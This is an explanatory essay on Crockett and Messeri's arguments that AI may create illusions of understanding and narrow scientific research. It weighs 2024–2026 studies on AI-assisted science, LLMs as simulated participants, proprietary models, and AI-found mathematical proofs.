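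In the forgiveness project, the Quant might predict people's answers with 97% accuracy by using a cue unrelated to why they forgive. Perhaps forgiving people write longer answers. The team might then wrongly conclude that it knows why people forgive. Scientists made this mistake before AI, and statisticians have long argued about whether prediction or explanation should come first. AI makes the problem worse when a model is so complex that nobody can see which cues it uses.

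Messeri and Crockett link the other two illusions to what they call scientific monocultures, in which one set of methods, questions or viewpoints crowds out the others. In farming, planting a single crop makes a field more efficient, but one pest can destroy all of it.

A "monoculture of knowing" develops when scientists favor the questions that AI is good at answering. With Surrogates and Quants, the forgiveness team could run a hundred studies in the time that one used to take, but all of them would be about written answers to written questions, and none about what happens when the two friends meet. Crockett made a similar point in Cummings (2024), *Doing more but learning less*, saying that if AI can imitate survey responses, experiments that measure physical behavior or face-to-face interaction may become unpopular because they are slower and more expensive. Scientists in such a monoculture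 have an illusion of "exploratory breadth", in which they believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test.

A "monoculture of knowers" develops when AI replaces people with different backgrounds and training. Messeri and Crockett draw on feminist philosophy of science, which holds that what researchers notice depends partly on their position in society. When most scientists came from similar backgrounds, they mistook their shared assumptions for a neutral view, and this became visible only as other people joined. When an LLM plays thousands of people, its answers about forgiveness reflect its developers' choices and the text in its training data, to which some groups contributed far more than others. Scientists may still think the answers represent everyone's ideas. Messeri and Crockett call this the "illusion of objectivity", in which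 scientists believe that a tool has no standpoint or represents all standpoints.

The evidence for these two illusions is much less direct than the evidence for the illusion of explanatory depth. Messeri and Crockett expect them if AI spreads through science, but cite no experiment in which scientists using AI overestimated the range of their own research. They rely partly on precedent. When social psychologists moved their studies online, they began to use more questionnaires and fewer measures of behavior, because questionnaires are easy to put online. Messeri and Crockett also cite a mathematical model in which companies that all use the same algorithm make worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm is accurate for each company. Research on human teams suggests that diverse groups solve complex problems better and produce more highly cited papers. Science could lose these benefits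 if it became less diverse, but the research doesn't show that AI will cause this.

People who build a tool to measure something like emotion make dozens of decisions that later users may never learn of. Messeri and Crockett cite the study from Crockett's own lab that introduced the outrage classifier as one example of such measurement.

### What they concede and recommend

Messeri and Crockett accept some uses of AI in science. They consider the risk low when researchers use it for routine tasks such as writing emails, or for work they could do themselves with enough time, such as writing code. They acknowledge that scientists can create a monoculture by rushing to adopt any new tool, but they think AI is more dangerous than earlier tools because it has uses in so many fields and because people treat it as a superhuman colleague.

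Messeri and Crockett think careful use would not remove the risk. Even if every scientist who used AI did so competently, those scientists would publish more, and their kind of research would take up a growing share of the total. They also do not expect better models to help much, since people may trust a more convincing tool even more. That seems right for the illusion of explanatory depth, but it is less convincing for the monoculture of knowing, which depends on AI being good at some questions and bad at others. If AI becomes useful for a wider range of questions, it should narrow research less.

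Crockett and Messeri recommend that researchers say which vision of AI they have in mind, work in teams with varied backgrounds, and learn some philosophy and social studies of science as well as the technical side. Crockett told Scientific American that funders, journals and universities should support a range of approaches, and might eventually have to set money aside for research that AI cannot do.

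Crockett went further in that interview than in the paper. When asked, they said it would not be an overstatement to call AI, at worst, an existential threat to human production of scientific knowledge. They also said that AI tools cannot address any research about human thought and behavior. Taken literally, that would rule out the machine-learning studies of outrage by Crockett's own lab.

### Does AI narrow research?

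Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) carried out the most direct test so far of the monoculture of knowing, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later published. They analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, they identified 310,957 (0.75%) as using AI. The model's classifications agreed well with those of human experts, scoring 0.875 on a 0-to-1 measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses.

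Individual scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. These differences may arise because ambitious or well-funded scientists are more likely to adopt AI. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation but does not rule it out.

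To measure the range of topics, the team used another program to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew random batches and measured how wide a region each one covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of data, whereas a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference. This fits Messeri and Crockett's argument that scientists will move towards questions that suit the tools.

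This comparison shows that AI papers are more alike than other papers are, but it doesn't show that AI use "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study, as Hao and colleagues write. Science as a whole becomes narrower only if AI research replaces other research, and with AI in fewer than one paper in a hundred over the period, most of the other research was still going on. Some of the gap may also come from how similarity was measured, because papers that share a technique share vocabulary, which could place them closer together even when their subjects differ. It would help to know whether papers that share another technique, such as electron microscopy, cluster as tightly.

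The study also provides limited evidence about the monoculture of knowers. Teams that used AI had 1.33 fewer people on average, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists (1.99 per team instead of 2.89). This is consistent with AI taking over work that junior colleagues used to do, but projects that suit AI may always have needed fewer people.

All of these results are about the natural sciences, whereas Messeri and Crockett thought the human sciences were especially vulnerable. Most of the data also predate LLMs, and among the most common methods counted as AI was principal component analysis, a statistical technique that predates computers. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in the most recent papers but call that analysis preliminary. They also measured what scientists published, not what they understood, so the claim that scientists will understand less, or believe they understand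 more than they do, still needs to be tested separately.

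## Simulated participants, company-owned models and public argument, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025 Crockett took the argument about AI to a general audience in the Guardian essay *AI is 'beating' humans at empathy and creativity. But these games are rigged*. Researchers had begun to report that LLMs outscored people at tasks such as writing a comforting message. Crockett objected that these contests make people act like machines, so a higher score for the LLM reveals little about human empathy or creativity.

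### Empathy contests

The empathy contests tend to follow one design. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) describes how researchers prompt an LLM to write empathic replies to short emotional passages. People reply to the same passages, and raters compare the results. Someone comforting a friend would usually know the friend's history, and could hug them or bring dinner. People in the experiment lack those advantages because everyone has only a few lines from a stranger. Crockett has since argued for studying what they call "thick empathy", which a short written reply cannot capture.

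There is still a good case for taking the results at face value. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, considers how the replies make people feel, and argues that AI could improve human welfare because it can simulate empathy without human biases. If the question is how people feel, it matters a good deal that readers find the AI's replies more caring. People have also comforted each other by letter for centuries, so writing is not an inferior form of empathy. And Crockett's own experiments on harm put anonymous strangers at computers, so if artificial conditions discredit the empathy studies, they count against those experiments too.

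The contests are reasonable evidence that LLMs can write messages people find caring, but poor evidence that anyone would be better off with an AI confidant, because they measure reactions to single messages rather than what happens over months. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports researchers' concern that support from an AI that always agrees could weaken human connection if it replaces real relationships. Crockett and Inzlicht discussed their disagreement in Inbar, Inzlicht and Tullett's podcast episode *What's Wrong With AI* (2026), where Crockett also explained what they think the label "AI skeptic" gets wrong.

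### AI surrogates and DEAD tasks

In 2025, Crockett and Messeri made a related argument about research methods in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, published online in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. AI surrogates, or simulated participants, are attractive partly because psychologists have relied too much on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. A psychologist who cannot afford to recruit farmers in the Andes could prompt an LLM to simulate answers from a thousand of them.

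Crockett and Messeri warn that psychologists could become more confident in their evidence even though it remains as narrow as before. They call this an illusion of generalizability, in which researchers believe their findings apply to more people or situations than they do.

*Which Humans?* (2023) gives the concern about people some direct support. It compared LLMs' responses to psychological measures with large cross-cultural datasets, and found that on cognitive tasks the models most resembled people from WEIRD societies. An LLM simulating an Andean farmer may therefore give answers closer to what an educated English speaker imagines such a farmer would say. Later models may differ from the 2023 models tested in the study.

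The concern about situations also applies to human participants. Crockett and Messeri describe much of cognitive science as relying on DEAD tasks, which are decontextualized, engineered, anonymized and disembodied. *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines* (Ross, 2026) reports Crockett's example of a game in which participants receive $10 and can share some of it with another participant. Participants do not know why the other person might need the money. The researchers engineered the game so that the only way to be kind is to give money away. Neither player knows who the other is, and both sit at screens. Someone who keeps all $10 may still be kind outside the game, for example by looking after a sick neighbor every evening.

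An LLM could reproduce exactly how much people give in this game, and researchers would still learn little about generosity. Running the game on ten thousand surrogates from fifty simulated countries would make the result look universal, but the result would still be about sharing $10 on a screen. Psychology already relied on such tasks before LLMs, and *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* similarly criticizes the field for weak theory and for putting experimental tasks and effects first.

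AI does make these tasks easier. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes an AI system that designed, ran and wrote up an online psychology experiment with 288 participants in about 17 hours of computing, not counting data collection. The participants were real people, so this was not a surrogate study. Such a system can run an online experiment from start to finish, but not a study of how neighbors help each other.

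### Tools instead of replacements

*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to the surrogates paper, calls its critique "correct but incomplete". The reply distinguishes LLMs that replace participants from LLMs that help researchers study a wider range of real people. Cross-cultural research is expensive, and some marginalized communities resist the usual recruitment methods. An LLM that helped a small team translate and sort interviews in six languages, with people checking its work, could make psychology less WEIRD.

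This distinction is sensible, but it works better for some of the reply's examples than for others. The reply also mentions historical populations, whom nobody can recruit. Researchers can use an LLM to analyze the letters these people left. But if they ask it to answer a questionnaire as a medieval peasant would, they are using it as a surrogate again, and they can't check its answers against those of real medieval peasants.

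Crockett doesn't reject tools of this kind. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, a 2026 essay for the journal *Daedalus*, they write that recent LLMs let their lab pursue questions that were out of reach a few years ago. So the disagreement is mostly about how often researchers will use LLMs only as tools when surrogates are cheaper.

AI might also help psychologists move away from DEAD tasks. In *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) argue that progress in AI makes it more practical to run experiments with natural tasks and behavior. One obstacle has been that older models of the mind could not handle anything so complicated. If they are right, AI could widen or narrow research, depending on how psychologists use it.

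### How well LLMs imitate people

Evidence from 2026 suggests that LLMs can reproduce average results well but predict individuals poorly. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) cites a project in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects from dozens of psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. GPT-4 also tended to exaggerate effects, and sometimes produced a significant result where the original study had found none.

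Hoq and Weninger ran a more detailed test on a single experiment, in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these, 244 saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline. For every rating, the researchers gave three LLMs the headline, any label and a short description of the participant, and asked each to rate the headline. They then analyzed the models' ratings exactly as they had analyzed the people's.

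| Measure | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 (9B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra credibility of headlines from one's own political side over the other side's (rating points) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | about 0 |
| Size of the labels' overall effect (partial η²) | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Correlation with the label's effect on people, by headline and political group | n/a | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

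Partial η² is roughly the share of the remaining variation in ratings that the labels explain. GPT-5.2 came close to the human results on all three measures. In Llama's results, the effect of the labels was about fifty times too large, and there was no political bias. Without human data, a researcher could not have told which model was more accurate.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, asked whether LLMs can simulate particular people. They split each answer into four parts:

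answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

Suppose people rate jazz 50 out of 100 on average (the item mean), and Ana rates it 80. If Ana rates everything about 5 points higher than others do, 5 of the extra 30 points are her person signal. The other 25 are her particular liking for jazz (the person-by-item signal), plus noise, which is whatever would change if she answered again next month. A program that predicts 50 for everyone can look quite accurate without using any information about Ana.

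Ahn and colleagues found something similar in four public datasets. In the one they analyzed most closely, the LLM's average answers to 133 questions correlated at 0.77 with people's averages. But across the four datasets, its predictions explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in how individuals differed from the average. In all four, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the LLM, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This comparison is demanding, because someone using surrogates may have no human answers to average, but it shows that the descriptions of each person did little to improve the models' predictions.

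Human inconsistency explains only some of this. In a dataset where about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variation between individuals was stable, and most of that was specific to particular questions. The LLM recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

More information about each person helped only a little. In the main dataset, predictions explained 0.1% of individual variation with no description, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. Newer models might be better, though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored below the older GPT-4.1. Training a model further on people's answers made the spread of its predictions more realistic, raising it from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but made it worse at predicting individuals. This supports Crockett and Messeri's warning that a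 tool can become more misleading as it becomes more convincing.

These results weaken the promise that simulated people will make samples more diverse, because they add diversity only if they differ in the ways real people do. The results matter less for a study that needs only an average effect, where GPT-5.2 did fairly well.

None of this tests the objection to DEAD tasks, because the human data also came from questionnaires and computerized experiments. Even if LLMs had matched every answer, Crockett could have replied that the tasks were too narrow. A better test would compare surrogates' predictions with what people do away from a screen, such as whether they help the neighbor.

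### The case against proprietary models

In the *Daedalus* essay, Crockett argues that social scientists cannot build reliable research on proprietary models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, whose workings and training data companies keep closed. Because OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained GPT on, researchers cannot properly examine the model's biases. Hidden training data also makes it hard to interpret a model's success in imitating human participants. If a published experiment was in the data, the model may be repeating the known result rather than predicting how people would behave.

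Companies also adjust their proprietary models without telling users, so the same prompt can produce different answers a few months apart. They eventually retire old models, and then nobody can rerun the original analysis. This is a serious problem for a field that has spent more than a decade trying to make its findings replicable.

Crockett's last concern is that, as public funding becomes scarce, more social scientists seek support from technology companies, which gives them reasons to choose questions that suit automated tools and don't embarrass the companies. Crockett connects this with the scientific monocultures that they and Messeri described in 2024. This account of the incentives is plausible, but showing that company funding has changed what social scientists study would require comparing research with and without it.

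Crockett co-wrote *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*. The comment recommends that psychologists prioritize open models and report how they used them in a standard way. GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for the behavioral and social sciences, is one attempt at such a standard. In *Daedalus*, Crockett also recommends building tools for specific scientific tasks, continuing to fund qualitative and ethnographic research, and requiring scientists to be more open about industry funding.

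Open models solve the problem of change, because a lab can save a copy of the model and another lab can run the same prompts on it ten years later. They don't necessarily solve the problem of hidden data, since many developers release a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) but not the text they trained it on. An open model can also have the same cultural biases as a closed one, and it can be wrong in the same way every time. Openness doesn't guarantee independence from industry either, since Google develops Gemma and Meta develops Llama.

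Open models can also be less accurate. In Hoq and Weninger's experiment, the proprietary model imitated people best. The two open models were small enough to run on a lab's own computers, so the result is weak evidence about open models in general, but a psychologist may still have to choose between the most accurate model and the most transparent one. Researchers studying how ChatGPT affects its users cannot substitute an open model.

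Other scientists share the concern about depending on a few companies. The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs* urges neuroscientists to agree on a collective statement, as mathematicians did with the Leiden Declaration.

### The 2026 keynote

Crockett brought several of these arguments together in a University of Pennsylvania keynote that Ross described in November 2026. The talk came from a joint project with Messeri on the history of AI and the future of human knowledge. Crockett argued that researchers have made the same mistake since AI began in the 1950s. The more they thought of minds as computers, the more they "lost track of all the ways they are not" and came to believe that computers could surpass every human ability.

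They applied this to papers that report AI models matching human performance with remarkable accuracy. Crockett accepted that the models match people on the tasks, but denied that a battery of DEAD tasks can represent all of human cognition, including whatever allows people to cure cancer or make captivating art. That is a fair criticism of the claim that a model captures the human mind. It is less useful for predicting what AI will be able to do, because a system doesn't need to think as people do to outperform them. People may also expect a lot from AI for bad reasons and still be right.

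Crockett also said that the US government is working with the technology industry to cut funding for basic science while increasing it for AI. As an example, Crockett cited a report by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, which they described as a plan to redirect federal research money from universities to technology companies. A plan is evidence of what an administration wants, but showing that money has moved in this way would require comparing budgets before and after. Crockett also criticized lucrative fellowships in which academics spend months training Claude to reproduce their expertise.

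### Do the answers matter?

Discussing OpenAI's use of AI agents to work on unsolved mathematics problems, Crockett quoted a Dartmouth professor who said that "just answering the questions is not the point". In this view, the point is what it takes to solve a problem and what people learn in the process.

The day after Ross's article appeared, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks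 every step. Lean's community certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

This somewhat weakens the idea that answers are not the point. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems that hold if the Riemann hypothesis, or a more general version of it, is true. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that the new proof covers the general version for a large family of functions. Theorems that depended on these results are now established, whether or not the people who use them understand the proof.

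It also weakens the keynote's suggestion that people expect too much from AI, at least in mathematics. But it fits the argument about DEAD tasks rather well. A proof is correct regardless of who wrote it or where, and a computer can check it. Nobody can check a theory of forgiveness that way, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI could replace psychologists or the people they study.

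Crockett's concern about understanding has more support. Nobody can learn much by reading 17 million lines, so mathematicians could be certain of the result before most of them could follow the argument. The delay may be short, though. A version with 76,000 lines appeared on November 25, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too.

People can also learn from proofs they did not find, though someone who struggles with a problem for years probably learns things that a reader of the solution does not. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*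 (2026) reports that human experts have gone through and understood another AI proof, of a conjecture about quantum computing.

It is less certain that enough people will do that reading. OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts in one day in October and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. Finding proofs this way takes much less human time than understanding them.

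STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules for this reason. Its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November.

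This is some of the best evidence so far that AI can lead scientists to produce more and understand less. It doesn't show that the scientists have an illusion of understanding, because an author who submits a proof they cannot follow may be well aware of it. The committee also chose to let authors and reviewers use AI. If the videos work, authors could use AI to find a proof but would still have to understand it well enough to explain it.
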